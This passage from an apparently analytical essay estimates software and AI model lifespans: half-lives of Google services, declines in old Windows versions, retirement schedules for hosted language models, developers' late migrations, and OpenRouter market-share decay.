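Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, reached a much shorter figure for the same company. In *Half-life of software as a service, services* (2018), he fitted an exponential curve to the lifespans of 134 services from the Killed by Google list. The half-life was 1,500 days, or 1,300 under a different assumption about the errors. The same method gave 2,600 days for mainframe software from the 1990s. An exponential curve implies a constant hazard, meaning that a service's risk of closing doesn't change with age. Jones found the curve a good fit, except that Google closed fewer very new services than it implies.

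All 134 services had closed, and leaving out the survivors can account for the whole gap between 1,500 days and Gwern's 2,824. Suppose that Google launched products at a steady rate from 2005 until Jones collected the data, a period W of 13 years, and that the hazard k was constant with a half-life of 2,980 days. A product that lasts for a time t appears on the list only if Google launched it at least that long before the list ends. The number of closed products with lifespan t is then proportional to

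e^(−kt) × (W − t)

The second factor makes long lives scarcer on the list than in reality. The numbers on the list fall at a rate of k + 1/(W − t), while true survival falls at a rate of k. An exponential fitted to the list would have a half-life of about 1,560 days near t = 0, 1,390 days at t = 1,000 and 1,160 days at t = 2,000. Jones's two estimates lie within that range. Google's launches weren't steady, so the close match is partly luck, but the bias is clearly large enough to produce estimates like Jones's.

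If this is right, the average life of closed products should rise as the list covers more years, even if Google's behaviour stays the same. Under the same assumptions, it would be 3.8 years after 14 years of launches and 5.2 years after 21, while the true average life stays at 11.8 years. The Next Web's *Average life of a dead Google product is just four years* (2019) reported an average of 4.1 years. Abakcus' *299 Products. One Graveyard* later reported 5.2 years for 299 products.

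A list of closed products gives an unbiased half-life only if launches have been going on for much longer than products last. In *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years* (2025), Jones argues that leaving out surviving products doesn't bias the estimate if a company always closes about the same percentage of its current products. The calculation above assumes a constant percentage, but the half-life still comes out at roughly half its true value because the record is short compared with the lifespans.

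This also complicates comparisons between companies. Jones suggests that mainframe software lasted longer than Google's because its market was more mature. The 7-year half-life for Microsoft, from a list of 141 closed products, could have the same explanation. But both are decades older than Google, so their long-lived products had more time to close and get onto the lists. The Microsoft list also omits products closed before 2000, many of them probably short-lived. By August 2025 Jones was describing his commercial figures as minimums of three years for Google, five for mainframes and seven for Microsoft.

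A list of closed products can't rule out a Lindy effect either. It omits products that are still running, including the longest-lived, so the lifetimes it records can look exponential even if the risk of closure actually falls with age. Jones's lists would therefore tend to hide a Lindy effect. Gwern's data are the right kind for detecting one, but they show at most a faint effect.

Jones's best evidence for a constant hazard comes from a different source. *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025) uses a record of 14,418 scientific programs, compiled by Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, that includes the projects still active. They treated a project as abandoned once six months had passed without a change to its code. Only 3 percent were abandoned in the first year. After that, Jones fitted an exponential to the Kaplan–Meier curve of each of three categories:

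| Category | Share of projects | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Code for one publication | 10% | just over 2 years |
| Code for one scientific field | 73.5% | about 4.5 years |
| Shared infrastructure | 16.5% | about 6 years |

Infrastructure probably lasts longest because many people depend on it and have a reason to keep it going. A project's purpose predicts how long it will last far better than its age does. Taken together, the projects would show a very small Lindy effect, because the short-lived publication code drops out first. With these half-lives, their combined hazard would fall from about 17 percent a year at the start to 15 percent after ten years.

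Abandoned software can also stay in use. A program that nobody has edited for six months may still run every day, and a large part of legacy-model risk comes from such software.

### Old versions of Windows

People can keep using software on their own machines after its developer has lost interest in it. Gwern quotes the journalist James Fallows, who could still run the organiser program Lotus Agenda nearly twenty years after it was discontinued. A superseded open-weight model is therefore more like a superseded version of an operating system than like a service that Google has shut down.

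The company StatCounter uses website visits to estimate each Windows version's share. Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and its successor, Windows 11, in October 2021.

| Date | Windows 7 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 41.86% | 42.78% |
| End of 2022 | – | 67.95% |
| End of 2023 | – | 67.42% |
| March 2024 | 3.04% | 69.07% |
| August 2025 | – | 45.65% |
| October 2026 | 0.43% | 25.22% |

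Windows 10's share barely moved during 2023, the second full year after Windows 11 superseded it, according to TechSpot's *Windows 10 holds strong*. The decline began as the end of support approached. *Nearly half of all desktop PCs now run Windows 11* (Knight, 2025) put Windows 10 at 45.65 percent six weeks before Microsoft stopped its regular security updates on 14 October 2025. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the share fell at a rate that would halve it in 28 months. Over the next 14 months, it fell faster, at a rate that would halve it in 16 months.

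Windows 7 followed a similar course. Microsoft ended mainstream support on 13 January 2015 and extended support on 14 January 2020, according to *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019). Three years after mainstream support ended, Windows 7 still ran on 41.86 percent of Windows computers, according to Gadgets 360's *Windows 10 Finally More Popular Than Windows 7 Worldwide*. Its share then halved about every 20 months until March 2024, and about every 11 months from then until October 2026.

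Each halving of a version's share would take longer than the last under a Lindy effect, but for both versions the halvings got quicker. The last few users of Windows 7 are disappearing faster than the majority did, which suggests they weren't an especially loyal core. The smallest shares are unreliable, however. According to tbreak's *Windows Just Dropped Below 60% Desktop Market Share for the First Time*, StatCounter could not identify the operating system of 21.45 percent of desktop computers in June 2026, up from 8.16 percent in May 2025, possibly because of bots and browsers that hide their details.

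Estimates of Windows 10's share depend on the counting method too. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported a share of 16.9 percent in July 2026, far below StatCounter's figures for that year. TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026) attributes the number to Lansweeper, whose software inventories organisations' computers. The gap may exist because home users upgrade more slowly than organisations.

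Windows 10 recovered briefly in July and August 2026 before declining again, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). Microsoft had by then extended security updates for private users to 12 October 2027, so they had less reason to upgrade quickly. Other users can't upgrade because their computers don't meet the requirements of Windows 11, and PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20 percent lower than a year earlier. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributes the recent switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10.

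So the hazard of an old Windows version depends much more on what Microsoft does than on the version's age. It stays low while free updates continue, rises around the date they stop, and changes when Microsoft moves that date or charges for later updates.

### Devices and servers that nobody updates

Home routers and internet cameras, which owners have little reason to pay attention to, can stay online after their manufacturers stop supporting them. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) covers 894 device models that D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear no longer supported. From June 2020 to May 2021, the researchers searched for these models weekly with ZoomEye, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The last search found 2,166,088 devices.

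The number hardly changed over 39 weekly searches, apart from a jump when the researchers added more models. But forty unsupported D-Link models were still on sale at Amazon, so new buyers may have made up for the devices that others threw away. The total can stay flat even when the hazard is high, if enough new units keep arriving. The same is true of an old open-weight model that people continue to download.

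End-of-support dates are better evidence of long lives. Of the 135 models still online with a known date, 73 had been without support for more than five years, and they accounted for 293,478 devices. The D-Link DSL-2640B router had 125,907 units online more than seven years after its support ended. These counts are probably too high. The researchers checked samples of ZoomEye's results for ten models and could confirm the model in only 24 to 70 percent of cases. Their weekly checks established only that a device answered.

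In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the replacement of one version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. A revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange between client and server. They drew 1,000 servers at random from the official registry and tested each with an old-style and a new-style request on 24 October and again on 24 November.

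In October, 626 servers revealed which version they used, and 79.7 percent of those answered only the old request. In November the figure was 72.9 percent of 549. This looks like quick progress, but most of it wasn't due to upgrades. The number of servers that answered only the old request fell from 499 to 400. Of those 499, 27 had begun to answer the new request as well, while 77 no longer revealed a version, most of them because they couldn't be reached. (Five others joined the group.)

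Of the 422 old-style servers whose version was visible both times, 27 (6.4 percent) upgraded in a month. At that rate, half would upgrade within about 10 months. But 16 of the 27 belonged to a single domain, and without it the rate is 2.7 percent, at which half would take 25 months to upgrade. Two observations are too few to show whether the rate is rising or falling, but they do show that a few operators can account for much of a transition. Wang and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier change of internet protocol, where large operators switched almost immediately and people who managed their own servers took years.

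None of the 27 stopped answering the old request, and the protocol's specification sets no date for retiring old versions. Many servers were behind even before the July revision. Of the 523 that accepted an old-style request in November, 338 offered the November 2025 version, 65 the June 2025 version, 103 the March 2025 version and 17 the original from November 2024. The March version was more common than the newer June version, which should not happen if age alone decided which versions disappear.

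Programmers who use other people's software also tend to stay with old versions. Most programs that rely on popular Java libraries keep the version they started with, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. About eight years after the release of Python 3, 49 of 51 applications in one study still worked with Python 2. In both cases the old version kept working, so nobody had to switch. Users of retired language models can't wait like this, yet most of the migrations that researchers have observed came after the retirement date.

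### Credit scores and medical software

Predictive models that institutions use can last longer still, because replacing one means changing rules and contracts as well as software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy a large share of US mortgages, have long required lenders to supply "classic" FICO scores, which estimate how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. These versions date from the mid-2000s or earlier. Their developer released FICO 8 in 2009, FICO 9 in 2014 and FICO 10T in 2020, but lenders selling loans to the two companies had to keep using the old scores.

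In 2018 Congress told the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to set up a process for approving other scores. The agency issued its rule in 2019 and approved FICO 10T and a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 in place of classic FICO. Classic FICO remained in use, about 16 years after it was superseded.

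A lender gains little from a more accurate score if the buyer of the loan won't accept it. The buyer has built its approval software and prices around the old score, and investors use it to judge bundles of mortgages. A replacement has to be tested on past loans and then adopted by lenders, buyers and investors at roughly the same time, and when that happens depends little on the old score's age.

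Medical software faces a similar obstacle. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which is a reason to leave a working model alone. Congress loosened this rule in December 2022 by letting manufacturers have planned changes approved in advance, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The FDA approved the first computer system for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and successors based on deep learning reached the market about twenty years later. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices gives the date it authorised each one but not when hospitals stop using it, so nobody can draw a survival curve from the list.

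### Where the hazard falls, and where it does not

A falling hazard is hard to find in these records. Gwern's curve for Google products is the best evidence of one, but a constant hazard fits its median nearly as well, and old products may look safer because of when Google launched them rather than their age. Pooling the research software projects would show a slight fall, but only because it mixes three kinds of project. Unsupported routers have lasted for many years, but we can't tell whether their hazard falls without knowing how many people bought them and when.

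Research software in each category has a roughly constant hazard after its first year, so a project's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The best forecast of its remaining life is the half-life of its category. Old versions of Windows have a rising hazard, so the Lindy estimate would increasingly overstate how long their remaining users will stay.

The mortgage scores fit none of these patterns. Their hazard was close to zero while the rules required them, and it changed when a regulator acted. Age also stops being useful for predicting how long a product will last once its closing date is known, as with GPT-4o. In mid-2026, Killed by Google listed Google Earth Pro, a desktop program then about 25 years old, as due to close in 12 months, whereas the Lindy estimate would have been another 25 years.

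## When providers switch hosted models off

Providers announce when they will retire hosted models, so the service lives of these models are easier to measure than those of most software. Zhang and colleagues put the median service life of the 141 text-model versions they studied at 16 months. The median was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google.

The figures exclude speech, image, search and long-context variants, and count an announced shutdown as an ending even if the date had not yet arrived. Google's page no longer lists models retired before November 2025, including the Gemini 1.5 family, so the 10-month median is weak evidence about Google's older models.

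### Few retirements in the first year, many in the second

Anthropic lists all its retirement dates, and most of its older model identifiers contain a date close to the release, so anyone can rebuild its part of the curve. From the Claude 3 family of early 2024 to December 2026, the company released 28 versions, not counting one preview. The table shows Kaplan–Meier estimates for these versions. A planned retirement counts as an ending, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. This applies to Claude Opus 4.5, which is due to retire on 22 January 2027.

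| Age | Under observation at the start | Retired | S(t) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 28 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 to 13½ months | 13 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 13½ to 15 months | 8 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 15 to 17 months | 5 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 17 to 26 months | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Fifteen versions drop out after the first row because they are less than a year old. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still active and has no retirement date, drops out at 14 months. The median is just under 15 months. This is slightly below Zhang and colleagues' figure for Anthropic, probably because they also counted earlier Claude models.

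No version was switched off in its first year, over about 225 months of combined service. Between 12 and 17 months, the hazard, or the chance that a version still in service would be switched off, averaged roughly 30 percent a month. Only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku lasted longer than 17 months, and two versions are too few to show whether the hazard keeps rising. Gwern saw the reverse pattern in Google's products, which seemed to close most often when young.

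### A version that has lasted 16 months

The Lindy estimate for a version that has been in service for 16 months is another 16 months. A constant hazard gives the same estimate, because if providers switch off half of all versions within 16 months of release, they will switch off half of the survivors within the next 16. Checking how much longer 16-month-old versions last therefore tests both estimates.

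OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's page together list shutdown dates for 29 dated text versions that lasted at least 16 months, or will have by their announced shutdown. Their median remaining life at 16 months was only 5 months, and the mean was about 8. If the Lindy estimate of 16 more months were the true median, 14 or 15 of them would have reached 32 months. Only four did, or five counting the later of the two dates OpenAI gives for a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. That is also fewer than the quarter, or about seven, that would have reached 32 months under the version of the Lindy effect in which the mean remaining life equals age.

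All the versions that reached 32 months were OpenAI models released before February 2024, and newer models have had shorter lives. The three Claude 3 models lasted between 17 and 25 months. The Claude versions released since October 2024 that Anthropic has retired or plans to retire last 12 to 16 months. OpenAI's dated versions of GPT-4o will have lasted 26 to 29 months, compared with 21 months for GPT-4.1 and 16 months for GPT-5. Kim cites trackers that show a steeper fall in service life, from 18–24 months to 6–12, but the companies' own dates don't support a fall that large. Even so, a survival curve that pools old and new versions will overestimate how long the newest ones will last.

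### Why the hazard rises

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A provider has to reserve chips for a model even if few customers still use it, and those chips could run a newer model that more people want. Providers therefore have more reason to retire a model as its customers leave.

Published minimum service periods make a model's retirement unlikely at first. Anthropic promises to serve each of its current models for at least a year. It retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the dates in their identifiers. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.5 ran until 24 November 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), and Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 23 November. But the minimum doesn't always predict when a model will be retired. An older copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives June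 2024 as the earliest retirement date for the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI shut down in March 2026.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch, or after 12 months if the developer has chosen a shorter term. Under a fixed term, the hazard of retirement is zero until the last day, when retirement becomes certain. GPT-4.1's retirement date on Microsoft's schedule was 14 October 2026, exactly 18 months after its release and three months before OpenAI plans to stop serving it. Microsoft makes exceptions, such as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which it kept on its schedule for more than 28 months. In 2025, Microsoft set only a minimum term, typically a year, followed by at least 60 days' notice.

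Providers also retire many models on the same day. OpenAI listed twelve entries, plus five families of fine-tuned models, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The oldest text version was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at 40 months, and the youngest were GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, at 18 months. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later that the shutdown had gone ahead, and by mid-November OpenAI had removed these models from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

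Clear-outs like this raise the hazard for old versions because they mostly remove models released before some cut-off. One decision may end a dozen versions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each version had been retired separately. Clear-outs sometimes remove young models too. OpenAI's shutdown of 23 July 2026 covered fifteen entries, mostly specialised variants for coding, search or speech, and two of the audio versions were less than ten months old.

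Announced dates can change. OpenAI postponed the end of its GPT-4o preview models for live speech from 24 March to 7 May 2026. In April 2026, Google changed the retirement date of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. Several customers reported in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, that their requests had begun to fail before then. According to Digital Matters, Google then planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from 1 December. The date can also depend on which of a company's platforms a customer uses. Another customer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* finding one Google page that listed a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 for the model and another that listed none.

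### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it after users protested, according to The Decoder (2026). Some subscribers had told the company they preferred the model's warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February, explaining that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their tone.

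Each day, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, but the total presumably includes free users, so the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it.

The remaining users objected strongly. Some told Fortune that GPT-5.2 was no substitute, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and about giving "plenty of notice". OpenAI had given 15 days' notice. It still removed the model, so the protests of August 2025 had delayed the removal by about six months.

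People who used the model through other services kept it for longer:

| Where people used GPT-4o | Last day or planned shutdown |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most subscribers | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the "chatgpt-4o-latest" version | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom assistants for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Microsoft's cloud, May 2024 version | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
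| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI announced the last of these shutdowns on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and the company gave no reason for the shorter notice. The article advises website owners to search their databases as well as their code for the model's name, because many plugins save it as a setting. An owner who set up such a plugin in 2024 may not remember which model it uses.

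### Most programmers move after the shutdown

Kim studied how programmers respond to retirements by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits, or saved code changes, in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to a retirement by comparing the model names in their messages with the retirement dates of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models or services that the provider had already shut down.

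An estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date (95 percent confidence interval: 79 to 84 percent). The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations that came after the shutdown, 9 percent came within a week of it and 55 percent within three months.

The amount of work needed to switch models doesn't explain the delay. About 78 percent of the projects only sent prompts to a model, and the typical change for these added six lines of code. Projects that used fine-tuned models added a median of 693 lines but were no later than the others. In 94 percent of migrations, programmers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into it instead of keeping it in a settings file. A few projects sent their requests through a layer of software designed to make switching models easy, but 70 percent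 of their migrations were still late. Kim's line counts don't include the time it takes to test a new model, which could be more work than changing the code. Few projects seem to have done much testing, though, as only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

Experience didn't make projects more likely to migrate on time. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 percent of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards. The median fix came 45 days after shutdown the first time and 22 days after shutdown in later retirements. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

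Customers rarely moved to a competitor when a provider retired a model. Of the migrations where the new model was named, 8 percent went to another provider, about 70 percent stayed with the provider that had retired the old model, and 16 percent added a second provider while keeping the first. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. The low switching rate also suggests that they lose little business by retiring models quickly.

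### How reliable the 82 percent is

Two people independently checked a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed closely on most questions. They judged only 62 percent to be real migrations away from a retired model. Many of the others updated a list of models or documentation. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, and Kim's correction for this raised the share of late migrations from 72 to 82 percent.

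A late migration doesn't always mean the program had broken. Among the real migrations after a shutdown, the checkers classed 40 percent as repairs, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 percent as tidying up. Some programmers may have stopped using the model earlier and corrected the code later. Others may not have noticed a failure because their programs hid the error; one program for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

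The study also misses abandoned projects and programmers who didn't name the old model in their commit message. It covers only public code, so companies with private code and staff who watch for retirements may do better. GitHub's search limits cut off the results for busy months. This is most likely to have affected the data on the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes up most of the Google data.

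### Whether longer notice helps

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025.

Kim found that most programmers missed such deadlines. With 60 to 76 days' notice, 86 percent of migrations from Claude 3 Haiku were late, 91 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97 percent from Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots that keep track of a conversation, and only 13 or 14 percent of those migrations were late. In Kim's statistical model, making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters.

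Grouping Kim's retirements by length of notice shows that most of this effect comes from the Assistants API:

| Notice | Retirements | Migrations | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–114 days | 6 by Anthropic | 1,756 | 86% |
| 179–234 days | 5 by OpenAI | 369 | 78% |
| 365 days | Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

Average notice was three times as long in the second group as in the first. Under Kim's model, this should have reduced the late share from 86 to about 54 percent, but the actual share was 78 percent. Even with six months' notice, 97 percent of migrations from an early GPT-4 model that could read images were late. The Assistants API was also unusual in that programmers had to rewrite part of their software to leave it, which, as Kim acknowledges, may have made them plan ahead. So a year's notice may well help, but there is much less evidence that six months works better than two.

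Whether the date is firm seems to matter too. In the week after each of three Claude shutdowns, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before the shutdown. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and migrations from it stayed at 23 to 29 a week from February through July, with no jump after either date.

### Who is still there at the end

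Kim left out commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so the sample excludes programmers who switched as soon as a better model appeared. Those programmers may account for most of the traffic, since Zhang and colleagues report that a typical version has only 2.5 percent of its peak market share left when the provider sends the final notice. The 82 percent therefore describes the customers who remain after most of the traffic has left.

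Most of these customers switched only after the old model had stopped working, even though the provider had announced the date, a better model had usually been available for months, and the change often took only a few lines of code. Many would probably have kept using the old model if it had not been shut down. Open-weight models have no such shutdown, so a small group of users could keep an old version running for much longer than any provider would.

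## How fast customers leave a hosted model

Most of a hosted model's customers leave long before its provider shuts it down. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly they leave, using weekly data from the OpenRouter marketplace on 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens (pieces of words) that each model processes, and multiplying these by list prices gives an estimate of each version's revenue. Most of the historical data comes from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages.

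OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one name in their code, and many chose the service for that reason, so they probably leave old models faster than most customers do.

### The share halves in about twelve weeks

The main results concern frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth of available models for capability when they entered the marketplace. New versions take a few weeks to catch on, so the measurement starts four weeks after entry. After that, the median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96 percent in a year. Across versions of all capability levels, the half-life was 13 weeks.

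GPT-4o's share rose to 18 percent but had fallen below 1 percent a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell more abruptly. It had more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025 but kept only about a quarter of that share four weeks after its successor came out. In general, though, a developer's own newer versions take only a tenth to a third of the share an old version loses, while rivals' newer versions take about four fifths by the main estimate.

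### Exponential or power law

Each halving takes the same time in an exponential decline, but successive halvings take longer under a Lindy effect. For the median frontier version, the first halving took 12 weeks, the second took 8, and later ones took between 12 and 16 each, depending on where one stops counting.

A second curve from Zhang and colleagues allows a sharper test. It covers 89 versions and gives the median share relative to each version's peak, by months since release. The table compares this curve with three simple ones.

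| Share relative to peak | Measured | Exponential through the first two points | Power law through the first two points | Power law with α = 1 through the first point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 months | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1/10 | 5.5 months | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 1/100 | 12 months | 10.1 | 19.1 | 115 |

The last column applies the median version of the Lindy effect to market share. With α = 1, the share is inversely proportional to age, so the share takes fifty times as long to fall to a hundredth as to fall to a half. The prediction is wrong by more than eight years.

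A steeper power law could fit better, but the one through the first two points (α = 1.85) reaches a hundredth seven months too late, while the exponential reaches it two months too early. The decline is therefore close to exponential, with some slowing at the end. The share halved every 1.4 months between the first two points and every 2 months between the last two. At that later rate, a year-old version would lose half its remaining share in about two months, whereas the Lindy estimate is another year. But three points on a median curve can't show how the slowest versions behave.

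### Why age matters so little

A simple model of how customers choose explains the near-constant rate. Suppose that a version's share is proportional to e^(θk), where k is its fixed capability and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. If its rivals' capability rises by g a year, the version's share falls at a yearly rate of

θ × (1 − s) × g

where s is its present share. Age does not appear in the formula.

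Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74 and g at 1.03, both on a scale built from benchmark scores. The average s for a frontier version in its first year is 1.6 percent. The rate is then 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 a year, which gives a half-life of 13 weeks, close to the 12 weeks observed. The agreement is good evidence for the explanation because the estimate of θ comes from comparing versions on sale at the same time, not from the fall in shares.

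The formula also gives forecasters a reason to track how fast rivals improve. If rivals improved half as fast, the half-life would double to 26 weeks for both old and new versions.

### A falling share can hide steady use

OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Suppose a version earns $10 in a market of $100. A year later, the market is $1,200 and the version's share has fallen from 10 percent to 0.77 percent, but the version still earns about $9.20.

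Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after they entered the marketplace, median revenue was only 8 percent lower than at four weeks. Developers rarely change a model's list price, so steady revenue means customers were sending these models roughly as much work as before.

The 8 percent figure makes old models look more durable than they are because it leaves out versions withdrawn during the year, which were losing share faster. It also depends on which versions count as frontier. Counting only the top tenth of each week's new releases leaves 34 versions, whose median revenue fell by 39 percent. OpenRouter's revenue also grew faster than that of the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

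The risk from legacy models depends on how many requests they receive, not on their market share. On OpenRouter, the risk from versions still on sale would hardly have shrunk in a year, although judging by market share alone would give a drop of more than nine tenths. At the largest developers' slower growth rates, between 22 and 33 percent of the risk would remain. If the market stopped growing, however, use of an old version would fall as fast as its share.

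### Programming and translation

How fast customers leave also depends on what they use the model for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve categories, and Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly frontier versions lost their share of tokens in each. The table shows seven of the categories. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, counts time from each version's peak share instead of from four weeks.

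| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Half-life from week four | Half-life from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 62 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 26 weeks |

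The seven-month half-life for role-play is probably too long. Role-play users are slow to take up a new model, so the first column averages several months of growth with the decline that follows. Measuring from the peak makes the half-life too short, because the peak is often a week when the share was high by chance and would have dropped afterwards anyway. The true half-life for role-play is probably between 12 and 29 weeks.

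Translation differs on both measures. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Programmers have more reason to switch, since a coding agent can fail outright if its model isn't good enough. The formula for the rate of decline works well on average across the twelve uses, but it predicts a half-life of about 22 weeks for translation, when no half-life was measurable from week four.

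A version could also lose share because the applications that use it are losing customers, even if no application switches models. To check this, Zhang and colleagues collected archived OpenRouter pages for 277 applications, each listing the ten models the application used most. Within a typical application, a frontier version's share halved about every 12 weeks, compared with 9 weeks for the same versions across the whole marketplace. The actual decline within applications is probably faster, because a version disappears from the page once it drops out of the top ten.

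The decline came entirely from applications switching models. The applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, which slowed the decline a little. Coding applications replaced models fastest, with a half-life of 7 weeks, compared with 17 weeks for role-play and creative writing. When estimates were included for versions that had dropped out of the top ten, the half-lives were 14 and 20 weeks, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gap.

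### Early customers who stay

Some customers stay with a model for months. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Most people who started later left quickly. Among GPT-4o mini users, only the group that started at its launch in July 2024 stayed.

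The proposed explanation is that the first model to solve a customer's problem keeps that customer, who then builds software around it. Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, presents the same charts to company founders and investors with slightly different numbers: almost 35 percent for Gemini after five months and roughly 40 percent for Claude after four. Aubakirova works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a technology investment firm, and the study's other authors work there or at OpenRouter. Both companies benefit if people believe a successful launch wins lasting customers.

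The underlying study also gives reasons for caution. It found no loyal launch group for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick, which the authors attribute to those models never having fitted an important task. But the authors couldn't read any prompts, so they inferred the fit from the loyalty it was meant to explain. They also counted users as retained if they returned in a later month, even after a gap, so retaining 40 percent of users may mean retaining much more or much less than 40 percent of the original use.

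*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's account-level records to follow about 19 million cases in which an account tried a model for the first time. In only about 5 percent of them was the account still using the model in the twelfth week. This doesn't contradict the 40 percent figure, because weekly activity is a stricter test than monthly activity and the 5 percent pools popular and unpopular models. It does show that the famous launch groups are exceptional.

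In the twelfth week, 6.9 percent of experienced accounts were still active, compared with 4.4 percent of the others. If experienced users are the first to try new models, this difference could explain part of the loyalty of launch groups, but it is much too small to explain most of it.

These records also contain the clearest sign of a Lindy effect among customers. About 60 percent of the less experienced accounts did not use the model again within twelve weeks. Over the next eleven weeks, the remaining accounts fell from 40 percent of the original group to 4.4 percent, an average loss of 18 percent a week. The weekly chance of leaving therefore fell from 60 percent to about 18 percent once an account had come back. The true fall is probably larger, because an account that skipped the twelfth week and returned in the fourteenth counted as lost.

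This early loss barely affects a version's revenue, presumably because people who try a model once spend little on it. Its share of revenue depends mainly on heavy users, who seem to switch at a steadier rate as better models appear.

### How a loyal minority could slow the decline

A version's use could still show a Lindy effect if some heavy users are much more loyal than others, because the less loyal ones would leave first.

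Suppose that 90 percent of a version's initial use comes from customers who leave at the rate measured for programming, a half-life of about 9 weeks, and 10 percent from customers who leave at the rate for role-play, about 29 weeks. If the market stays the same size, the version's use would change as follows:

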